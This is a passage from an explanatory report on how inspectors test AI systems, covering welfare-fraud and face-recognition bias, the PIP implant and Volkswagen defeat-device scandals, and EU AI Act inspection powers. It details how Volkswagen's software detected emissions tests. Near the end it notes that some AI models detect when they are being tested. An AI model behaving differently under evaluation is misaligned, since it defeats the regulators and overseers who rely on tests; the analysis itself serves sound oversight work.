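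The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed to the journalists that it had not used the script, which seems to conflict with its statement that its own tests had found bias, unless staff tested the model in some other way. A document reviewer who found the script might well have counted it as a safeguard. If staff had run it every year and filed the results, the file would have shown some of the differences that the journalists later found, but not the one for language, which the script did not check. Those results would have come from running the model, so an inspector who reads the file still depends on the owner to run the right test.

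The British case gives the sceptic more support. The Home Office had test results showing differences between groups in 2022, and police chiefs had NPL's results in 2024. The ICO could have learned of the bias by reading either set, without a new test. It lacked a copy, and a rule requiring the Home Office to send every such result to the regulator would have fixed that. Documents, rather than a test, also revealed the argument over the threshold.

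Even so, the Home Office had no measurements to share for the conditions under which the police work, because nobody had made them. NPL's report does not cover blurred stills from security cameras or searches of the full 19 million photographs. The way a report breaks down its results can also hide the worst ones. If NPL had reported its results by gender and by ethnicity but never by both together, the highest figures at a threshold of 0.80 would have been 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people. Both figures are correct, but a reader would not have suspected from either that the software returned a stranger in one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database.

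## Implants certified from a file, and diesel cars that passed the test

The Rotterdam welfare model and the British police software at least matched the descriptions in their owners' files. Two product safety scandals show that inspectors cannot always rely on files or tests. A French company filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while its certifier kept renewing its approval. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the American pollution limit in the laboratory but exceeded it many times over on the road. Neither product was a learned system, but investigators eventually worked out in detail how each company got past its inspectors.

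### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in the south of France. Under the 1993 EU directive then in force, implants needed no government approval before sale. The maker instead hired a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to check products against the legal requirements. (The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some AI systems.) PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company.

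According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality management system, examine the design of the implants and monitor them once they were on the market. A quality management system is the set of procedures a factory follows to make every item as designed, including its checks on raw materials. PIP's paperwork named an approved medical-grade gel, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone, so the design on file could be sound even though patients received something else.

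*Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in a patient's later lawsuit, lists eight visits that TÜV Rheinland made to the factory between November 1998 and March 2008, all announced in advance. In those years, TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant examined. The warnings gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone and any papers that mentioned it. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered them to deceive the auditors. The directive allowed TÜV Rheinland to visit unannounced and to run tests while it was there. French authorities found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

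Checking the implants themselves could have been simple. Suppose half the implants in a warehouse contain the wrong gel. If an inspector picks five at random and sends them to a chemist, the probability that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Small samples are much worse at finding rare defects. If one implant in a hundred were bad, the inspector would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. But PIP substituted the gel on a large scale. An accountant might have caught it by comparing how much approved gel the company had bought with how many implants it had made.

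Even a careful reading of a design file cannot show whether the product matches it. Somebody has to examine the product, or at least evidence other than what the company prepared for the inspection.

### What the Court of Justice decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French findings. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that unannounced audits, product tests and a proper review of the business records would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

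According to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, the EU court ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But it had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

That condition does little against a hidden substitution. The evidence was in the gel and the purchase records, and a notified body with no duty to look at either could go for years without learning anything that obliged it to act. However, the directive said only that notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits, and the judges would have had to stretch that wording to read a general duty into it.

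The Court also confirmed that, for the riskiest class of devices, the notified body's job was to protect the people who use them. But the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the Court left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages, and that those courts were already divided. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had so far ruled the other way.

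Courts reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in 2020, in a health insurer's case, it accepted that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages. In France, an appeal court reversed the Toulon ruling, but the highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

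### Visits without warning

By the time of the Luxembourg ruling, the Commission had already asked notified bodies to make checks that the directive did not require. *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) asked them to compare the quantity of approved raw material with the quantity of finished products, make unannounced audits, and test a recently made sample during the visit, preferably one from the production line. According to MedTech Intelligence, at least two auditors would come for at least a day, at least once every three years and more often for high-risk devices, and the manufacturer would pay.

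The visits were also supposed to be unpredictable, according to the trade publication Clinica (2013). If auditors needed a visa, the manufacturer was to give them an invitation with no fixed visit date. Notified bodies then had to work out what a test on a factory floor should consist of and where to do it. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Guidance for the Interpretation and Implementation of the Commission Recommendation on audits* (2014) addresses these questions.

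The Commission's recommendation was not binding, however, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported fresh uncertainty after the Schmitt judgment. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted two months later, removed that uncertainty by making unannounced visits a legal duty. Notified bodies that audit a manufacturer's quality system must now make one at least every five years, rather than every three as the Commission had recommended, and may not tell the manufacturer their plans. They must test a sample from production against the technical documentation, or take devices from the market and check those.

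The chemist testing the sample still needs the file to know what the gel should be. This kind of test cannot show whether the approved gel was a good choice.

### A test that every carmaker knew

Car regulators avoided TÜV Rheinland's mistake because they had long required measurements on actual vehicles. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every model it sells. To get one for the diesel cars in this case, the manufacturer had to measure their exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust.

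The main American test cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km, with a top speed of 91 km/h and many stops. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the conditions are fixed and public so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. Engineers therefore also know what the car will be doing at each second of the test.

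The EPA also required documents in which a manufacturer had to describe and justify every device that senses something, such as speed or temperature, and adjusts the emission controls in response. If such a device weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, it is an illegal "defeat device". Volkswagen described its diesel technology to the regulators in detail but left out the defeat device, according to the statement of facts in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. The regulators' file was therefore false by omission, and a real test result supported it.

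### How the software recognised the test

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Around 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American NOx limit and attract enough buyers. Their engineers adapted an idea from Audi, a company in the same group, and wrote software that behaved differently during tests. When some of the engineers objected in November 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

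Contag and colleagues reconstructed the software's logic from engine programs and technical documents, many of which circulate among people who tune their own cars. The engine computer came from the supplier Bosch, whose documents called the relevant function the "acoustic condition". It compared the distance driven since the start with stored pairs of curves. Each pair formed a band around the distance a car would have covered at each moment of a particular test. The car stayed in its clean mode at time t as long as at least one band i satisfied

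Lᵢ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ Uᵢ(s) for every moment s from the start up to t

where d is the distance driven, and L and U are the lower and upper edges of the band. Once the car had strayed from every band, the software switched to a road mode in which the emission controls did less. For example, a car on the FTP-75 cycle has travelled about 5.8 km after 505 seconds. Someone in a traffic jam who has covered 2 km by then cannot be taking that test.

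The software could make a car run clean on the road by mistake without anyone noticing, so long as it never let the car run dirty in the laboratory. But too much clean running seems to have damaged the cars. In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode when it recognised a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. In the versions that Contag and colleagues found, turning the wheel by more than 20 degrees for about a second could rule out a test.

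Carmakers had done this before, though more crudely. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

### Three diesels on the west coast

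European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, then commissioned West Virginia University to measure American models. Its team rented two cars and got a third from a private owner. The project award was about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers.

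Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They called the cars A, B and C, but Thiruvengadam later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. To analyse the exhaust in traffic, the team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system and drove it along set routes in California. The table gives average NOx emissions as multiples of the legal limit of 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 grams per kilometre).

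| | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not driven |
| City, San Francisco | Not driven | 19 | 1.2 |

The Los Angeles city route closely follows the streets that American officials originally used to develop the FTP cycle, which makes the comparison especially awkward for Volkswagen. The Passat emitted less than half the limit in a laboratory version of that kind of driving, on rollers, but 19 times the limit on the streets themselves.

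Thompson and colleagues had checked the more innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The portable equipment and the laboratory's instruments agreed on NOx to within about 5% on a European test cycle. All the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, because diesel emission controls work poorly when cold. The BMW, also a diesel, stayed close to the limit in the same cities. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. It averaged six times the limit, although it complied on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

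Still, none of this proved cheating. The BMW also exceeded the limit almost tenfold on the mountain road, and a high reading on one hard route may only mean that the route overloaded the emission controls. The team suggested that the Passat might have done so much worse than the BMW because its catalyst was too small, or because it injected less of the fluid that breaks down NOx so that drivers could refill it less often. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens were "operating as intended", when in fact Volkswagen had programmed the cars to control emissions fully only during tests.

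A wider study that followed in October, ICCT (2014), combined the American measurements with European ones, for a total of 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 km.

### How California proved the cause

Volkswagen told the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the figures. In December 2014 the company recalled cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars and found them hardly any better.

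Its engineers then changed the laboratory test by driving one section of the FTP-75 cycle repeatedly, and NOx emissions rose as the drive went on. Volkswagen could not blame hills or traffic, because the car was repeating the same few minutes on rollers. A car that had recognised the standard test would behave this way, since after enough repetitions the distance it had driven would no longer match any stored band.

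CARB and the EPA also said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. According to CARB (2015), Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had used a defeat device. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September. The software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States, according to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015). In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony counts and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*).

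The university researchers needed no legal powers to find the gap between laboratory and road emissions, because anyone can rent a car. Getting the manufacturer to explain the gap required a regulator that could block sales of the next year's models.

Contag and colleagues later wrote a program that searches engine software for paired curves of the kind Volkswagen used. It successfully analysed 924 versions, taking under two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406, of which 333 had at least one test profile switched on. The program could find only devices built on that principle, so the researchers had to identify the one in the Fiat 500X by hand. That device used a timer, relying on the fact that emissions tests are short.

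### Tests that are harder to recognise

A manufacturer can pass a predictable test without achieving what the test is for. American regulators did check cars after sale, but they used the same laboratory cycles, according to Thompson and colleagues. The software would have recognised those cycles as easily in an old car as in a new one. Lorries, unlike cars, already faced checks outside the standard cycles.

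Regulators first responded by no longer telling manufacturers exactly what the test would be. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the change to 25 September 2015, when the agency added screening for defeat devices to its checks. It warned carmakers that it might use any driving cycle and conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. CARB also wrote to them, announcing enhanced procedures for modern diesels, and by November it had used its new screening on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger, 3.0-litre engines, which also turned out to have a defeat device.

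An inspector has to vary any condition the software might use to detect a test. A new speed curve would defeat Volkswagen's stored bands, but a timer like Fiat's would still work if the new test were as short as the old one. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method for varying vehicle tests, so that governments and outsiders can look for suspicious changes in emissions without reading the code.

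In Europe, the problem extended well beyond one company. After the scandal, British, German and French authorities tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers did not deny that their software turned the emission controls down, but argued that the law allowed it under exemptions for conditions that might damage the engine. Even a regulator that had measured excess emissions on the road could therefore still have to argue over whether a particular shutdown was justified.

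The EU had been considering two ways to improve its test before the scandal broke: random driving cycles in the laboratory, and road tests with portable equipment. It chose the road. From September 2017, new models had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one, with a limit that the law calculates as

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The laboratory limit for a diesel car was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and the conformity factor was at first 2.1, so the road limit was 168. This allowance was generous, and the EU later reduced it, but both Volkswagens in the West Virginia study still exceeded 168 on every set route they drove in California, where their lowest average was 344. More importantly, a car could now fail for its exhaust emissions on the road, whether or not anyone could find the cause in its software.

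Road tests also have limits, which manufacturers know. A European road test is valid only if the route climbs no more than 1,200 metres per 100 km. The mountain route near Los Angeles rose about 1,000 metres in 59 km, or about 1,700 metres per 100 km, so the BMW's worst result would not have counted in a European test.

The EU also extended checks to cars already in use, which both manufacturers and independent laboratories can test. Before Regulation 2018/858 took effect in September 2020, the national authority that had approved a model also decided whether anything was wrong with it. Now national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and at least five a year.

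The same regulation requires the Commission to carry out laboratory and road tests or have others do so. The Commission can test without first suspecting a manufacturer, and it can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. Approval authorities also gained the right to access the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. The vehicle rules thus combine reviews of documents and code with laboratory and road tests, and they no longer leave the decision to test to the authority that granted the approval.

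### How far the comparison holds for learned systems

PIP's kind of substitution is easier with software. A provider can replace the model behind a service overnight with a smaller one that costs less to run, without having to hide any physical materials. But software can also be easier to identify. A program can compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from a model file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. Every exact copy of a model is the same, so an inspector doesn't need a sample of 300. The hard part is confirming that the provider's servers are running the file the inspector examined, with the same settings and filters.

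The implant case is less helpful once the product has been found to match its file. An implant's specification names the gel, and once a chemist has confirmed that the implant contains that gel, its properties are largely known. A learned system's technical file does not determine its behaviour in this way, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with retrained models showed. Rotterdam's welfare model would have passed a test that only confirmed that the deployed version was the documented one.

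Predictable tests can cause the same problem for learned systems as for diesel cars. With learned systems it can happen without cheating, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data by accident. Varying the questions helps, as varying the driving cycle did.

Finding the cause would be harder than it was with Volkswagen, where people had written the rule that recognised the test and left behind emails, objections from colleagues and curves that a search program could find. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, and a developer need not have written a rule for this, so there may be no line of code to find and no meeting at which a supervisor approved it. The European approach to road emissions limits the result without requiring proof of its cause, so it looks more useful for learned systems than the American search for a defeat device.

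That approach would not transfer easily to AI systems. NOx is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and regulators can describe most ordinary driving with a few variables, such as speed, slope and temperature. The law rarely limits how much more often a fraud model may flag women than men, and people might use a chatbot in too many ways to describe with a few variables. An authority that tests such a system may have to argue over what counts as a failure as well as over the measurements.

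Cars and AI systems also differ in how easily testers can get access to them. The West Virginia team needed a rental agreement and some equipment, while the journalists who tested Rotterdam's model spent almost two years asking for it. Volkswagen could not see who was driving a car after selling it. The provider of an online service, by contrast, handles every request itself and may be able to recognise an inspector by account, location or pattern of questions, much as Uber recognised city officials. An unannounced test would therefore require accounts and traffic that the provider cannot tell apart from those of ordinary users.

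## High-risk AI systems in the EU: documents first, then testing

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets inspectors test a system without a rental agreement or a city's goodwill, but it usually expects them to read the documents first. How strict this is depends on who is inspecting. A notified body can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. A market surveillance authority can start testing almost at once. An equality body has to find the documents insufficient and then ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test.

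These rules mainly concern "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. AI for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, border control and policing, is also high-risk. Most of the Act's inspection rules do not apply to vehicles, aircraft or, since July 2026, machinery, because these follow their own sector laws.

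### Most providers check themselves

For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. It tests the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance, writes a technical file, checks its own quality management and signs a declaration that the system complies. The file must contain signed test reports and explain how the provider looked for potentially discriminatory effects. Nobody outside the company has to read the file or run the system before it goes on sale.

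*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that biometric systems, such as face recognition, are currently the only Annex III systems that concern notified bodies. Even their providers may assess their own systems if they follow official technical standards written for the Act, but those standards are late.

When a biometric system that police or immigration authorities will use needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body. For police systems, that authority is the data protection authority or another with similar independence. Under such a rule, the Information Commissioner's Office might have examined the Cognitec face search software before British police used it, instead of learning about its error rates four years later.

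### What a notified body may demand

A provider that needs a notified body applies to one of its choice. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical file and, where necessary, gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

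A notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it gives reasons, and all other reasonable ways of checking compliance "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

A notified body only has to be dissatisfied with the provider's tests to carry out its own. This is a fairly low bar, because the body judges for itself whether the provider's tests were good enough and does not have to prove that they were wrong. However, a notified body that wants to keep its client can use the words "as appropriate" as an excuse not to test.

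Since these tests come before access to the model, they will normally be black-box tests. A notified body could measure how often a face recognition system mistakes one person for another, but it would have to justify its need for white-box access before it could calculate which small changes to a picture would fool the system.

If the system breaks the rules on training data, the notified body must refuse the certificate, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, during which it may run further tests. Annex VII does not require unannounced visits, although the EU made them compulsory for medical devices after the breast implant scandal.

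AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires. The July amendment, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the rules on periodic audits to those systems. A notified body that certifies a diagnostic system can therefore test it again later. But not every such product has to go to a notified body. Where product law lets manufacturers rely on official standards and assess themselves, they may still do so as long as they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements.

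### What a market surveillance authority may demand

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, providers must give market surveillance authorities, which check systems already on sale, full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data that the authorities need for their work. The authorities may also ask for remote access to the data, for example through a programming interface.

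Access to source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. This condition is slightly easier to meet than the one for notified bodies, which must have both exhausted other checks and found them insufficient before they can see a trained model.

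Testing therefore comes before source code, but Article 74 does not make an authority read the file before it tests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on checking products, also applies to AI systems. Under Article 14 of that regulation, market surveillance authorities can:

- demand documents, technical specifications and data, and get access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance
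- open an investigation on their own initiative
- enter business premises and inspect without warning
- obtain samples, including under a false identity, and examine and reverse-engineer them
- restrict or ban a product if the company does not correct a fault.

The AI Act also allows authorities to carry out unannounced inspections and examine samples remotely. An official could, for example, open an account with a provider under an assumed name and send test inputs to the system. TÜV Rheinland's auditors did nothing comparable in ten years of visits to the implant factory.

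Regulation 2019/1020 does not require an authority to find the documents insufficient before testing a system, but the authority's demands must be proportionate to the purpose of the measure and the actual or potential harm. The regulation describes an authority's ordinary work as checking documents and, "where appropriate", making physical and laboratory checks. Authorities must take due account of test reports from accredited bodies, and a member state may require its authority to act through a court. An authority with a small budget could easily treat these provisions as a reason to start with the documents.

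Undercover testing works best for products that anyone can buy. A bank may have built its credit model for its own use, and an employer may have adjusted a hiring tool to its past decisions. An inspector who opened a new account would then get a different version from the one that affects people. To test the deployed version, the authority has to approach the company using it, which removes any surprise.

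Article 74 also suits ordinary software better than learned systems. It sets conditions for access to source code but does not mention parameters, although the code of a learned system may reveal little without them. A provider could argue that parameters are as sensitive as code and deserve the same protection, while an authority could reply that they are technical data about the product, which it may demand under the general law. The drafters knew that parameters differ from source code, because Annex VII names the trained model and its parameters.

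### What an equality body may demand

Some public bodies enforce EU law on fundamental rights but don't supervise products. They include equality bodies, which deal with discrimination complaints. Article 77 of the AI Act sets out the powers of these public bodies, and each member state has to publish a list of them.

The July 2026 amendment changed how rights bodies get documents. Before it, a rights body could request any documentation that the Act required for high-risk systems in Annex III, and it only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must send its request to that authority, which gives it the material after obtaining it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Commission's *Article 77* still shows the old rule, with a notice that the page does not yet include the amendment.

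The new wording is broader in other ways. It covers information as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format and is no longer limited to Annex III. According to the amending regulation's introduction, rights bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, so the importance of the indirect route will vary from country to country.

Under paragraph 3, if the documentation is "insufficient to ascertain whether an infringement" of fundamental rights law has occurred, the rights body may make a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the high-risk system. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the rights body. The wording of this paragraph has not changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* places the old and new texts together and shows amendments only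 to the heading and to the rules on access and cooperation.

The amendment keeps the paragraph's wording but changes how it works. A rights body has to judge the documents before it can request a test, and it now receives them through the market surveillance authority. If the authority is slow to pass them on, it also delays the test.

Article 77 does not specify whether the authority or the provider operates the system during testing, how much access the testers get, or who pays. It also does not specify what happens if the authority thinks the documents were sufficient. The authority "shall organise the testing", which suggests that it cannot simply refuse, but it could claim that the rights body had not met the condition for requesting a test.

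### What the AI Office may demand

The amendment also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act at EU level. It is now solely responsible for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. One example is a hiring assistant that an AI company builds on its own chatbot model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for most deployers, such as an employer that buys the hiring assistant.

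The new Article 75a, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, gives the AI Office all the Article 14 powers of a market surveillance authority. The Office can inspect remotely or on site, copy records, question staff and seal premises. If national law requires a judge's permission for an on-site inspection, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

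The AI Office can also order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It does not have to find the documents insufficient first, and it can use its powers before opening a formal investigation. It can bring in outside experts and order the company to keep data and documents. To force a company to submit to an investigation or inspection, it can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

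Article 75a does not define "access", so a company might offer a supervised demonstration while the AI Office might want an account with its usage limits lifted. By contrast, Article 92, which covers general-purpose models, expressly provides for evaluations. According to the amending regulation's introduction, the AI Office may not use a general power to get around limits on a more specific one, so it probably can't use an access order to obtain source code without meeting the conditions in Article 74.

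For AI built into large platforms, the AI Office again starts with documents, reviewing the risk assessments and audits that platforms already produce under the EU's Digital Services Act. This does not limit its power to investigate afterwards.

| Inspector | Condition for testing the system | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | The provider's tests do not satisfy it | Trained model and parameters, after all other reasonable means have failed |
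| Market surveillance authority | The test is proportionate | Source code, after other checks are exhausted or prove insufficient |
| Equality body or other rights body | The documents cannot settle whether there was an infringement; the market surveillance authority organises the test | None of its own under the AI Act |
| AI Office | The test is proportionate | Access to the system by order; source code on the same conditions as above |

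### Powers that began before the duties

The provisions on market surveillance have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

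The postponement leaves rights bodies with little to use for now, because it also delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk and the duty to write a technical file. An equality body that sends a request under Article 77 in December 2026 may find that the company has not yet had to write the documents. It would also have little basis for insisting on a test of a "high-risk AI system", because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk would not yet apply.

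Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model, and the Act will apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's fraud model, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly.

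It is unclear how this applies to a learned system that the provider retrains every month. Its structure and purpose may stay the same while its behaviour changes, as happened in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. If regulators do not count retraining as a significant change of design, a tool could behave quite differently from the version sold in 2027 and still remain outside the Act.

### A hiring tool under suspicion

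This invented case shows how the steps fit together. In 2028, a dozen people with Arabic surnames complain to an equality body that a supermarket chain rejected their job applications within minutes. The chain ranks applications with a tool that a software company in another EU country first sold that year. EU law forbids employers to put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason, even unintentionally.

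The equality body already knows what test it would like to run. It would write 500 pairs of realistic applications in which only the surname differed, and send them through the tool with the supermarket's settings. If the tool shortlisted only the applicant with the local surname in 60 pairs and only the applicant with the Arabic surname in 20, the difference could be checked with

z = (60 − 20) ÷ √(60 + 20) ≈ 4.5

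If surnames made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. Pairs in which the tool treated both applicants alike do not affect this calculation. If the tool never sees surnames, the test would have to vary other clues, such as languages or schools. Preparing good applications might take a week or two, while running them through the tool might take minutes.

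The equality body first asks the market surveillance authority in its own country for the technical file and explains why it needs the file to do its job. Meanwhile, it can question the supermarket directly if national law allows, but the supermarket may not have the software company's file.

The authority has to obtain the file from the software company. If only an authority in the company's own country can enforce the request, the requesting authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. It can then send a reasoned request to the foreign authority, which may refuse if it decides that the request doesn't adequately explain why the information is needed, or if helping would seriously disrupt its own work.

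If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the authority may need information about that model too. *Chapter IX*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the original Act, includes a procedure for getting that information through the AI Office, and the amendment left the procedure in place. If the software company developed both the tool and the model, the AI Office supervises the company. The national authority can ask the Office to act but must give well-founded reasons for suspecting an infringement, and it may need the test to find those reasons.

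| Step, where it applies | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| National authority obtains the file for the equality body | "Without undue delay" |
| Company may comment before a formal order | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is urgent |
| Authority in another country supplies information | 30 days |
| AI Office supplies information about another company's model | 30 days |
| AI Office announces whether it will use its powers | 4 months |
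| National authority organises the test | "A reasonable time" |

Not every case involves all these steps, but a comment period and a request abroad could together take about six weeks, even if everyone met the deadlines. The steps without a deadline could take much longer, and the supermarket can keep using the tool in the meantime.

The software company may also update the tool while the authorities correspond. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data and documents, but the list of minimum powers for national authorities does not include this power. An equality body would therefore be wise to ask the authority at the start to secure a copy of the version in use. Serious incidents include breaches of fundamental rights law, and after one, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later inquiries into the cause. This rule helps only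 if someone has recognised the rejections as a serious incident.

After receiving the file, the equality body has to show that it is insufficient. This is easy if the software company measured differences by sex and age but not by ethnic origin, because the equality body can point to the missing result and request a test. Such a gap would be understandable, since the Act lets providers use data on ethnicity to detect bias only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate.

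A file with a reassuring result is harder for the equality body to challenge. It might contain a signed report that applicants of different ethnic origins reached the shortlist at the same rate, based on data from the company's own country and the tool's default settings. The equality body can argue that the supermarket has different applicants and settings, but it cannot show that these differences matter without running the tool. The company can answer that the file covers ethnic origin and that a dozen complaints prove nothing.

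The equality body may do better to persuade the market surveillance authority to open its own investigation. The authority has to consider complaints and information from other public bodies when it decides what to check, and it does not need to find the file insufficient before testing. However, it enforces the AI Act, not employment law, so it would have to treat the case as a possible breach of the Act, for example of the rules on bias in training data. It may also have more urgent systems to check.

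### Reasons for reading first

Cost is a good reason to begin with documents in most cases. An authority can read several files for the price of one careful test, and some files will show a breach without any test. Testing also takes up the time of companies that comply, since they have to help inspectors run their systems. Regulation 2019/1020 allows member states to recover the cost of testing from companies only in cases of non-compliance, so the authority pays for any test that finds no breach.

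The argument is weaker for a hiring tool than for a car or an implant. Much of the cost of testing software lies in getting access, choosing inputs and agreeing on what the outputs mean. Once that is done, running another 500 applications through the tool adds almost no cost. A long exchange of letters about whether the documentation is sufficient could easily cost more than the test.

The need to protect trade secrets explains the conditions on access to source code and parameters, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has copied most of what makes it valuable. It does not explain why a black-box test should have to wait for documents, since the test reveals the tool's answers to a few hundred applications, while the documents can reveal its design and the provider's data.

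A rule that inspectors should normally read the file before testing is sensible, partly because companies need legal certainty about when an authority can interrupt their work. A court can also review a demand more easily if the authority had to give reasons for it. If the company states in the file that the tool is for ranking warehouse applicants and reports a certain accuracy, inspectors can test that claim, and the company cannot complain afterwards that they used the tool for the wrong job.

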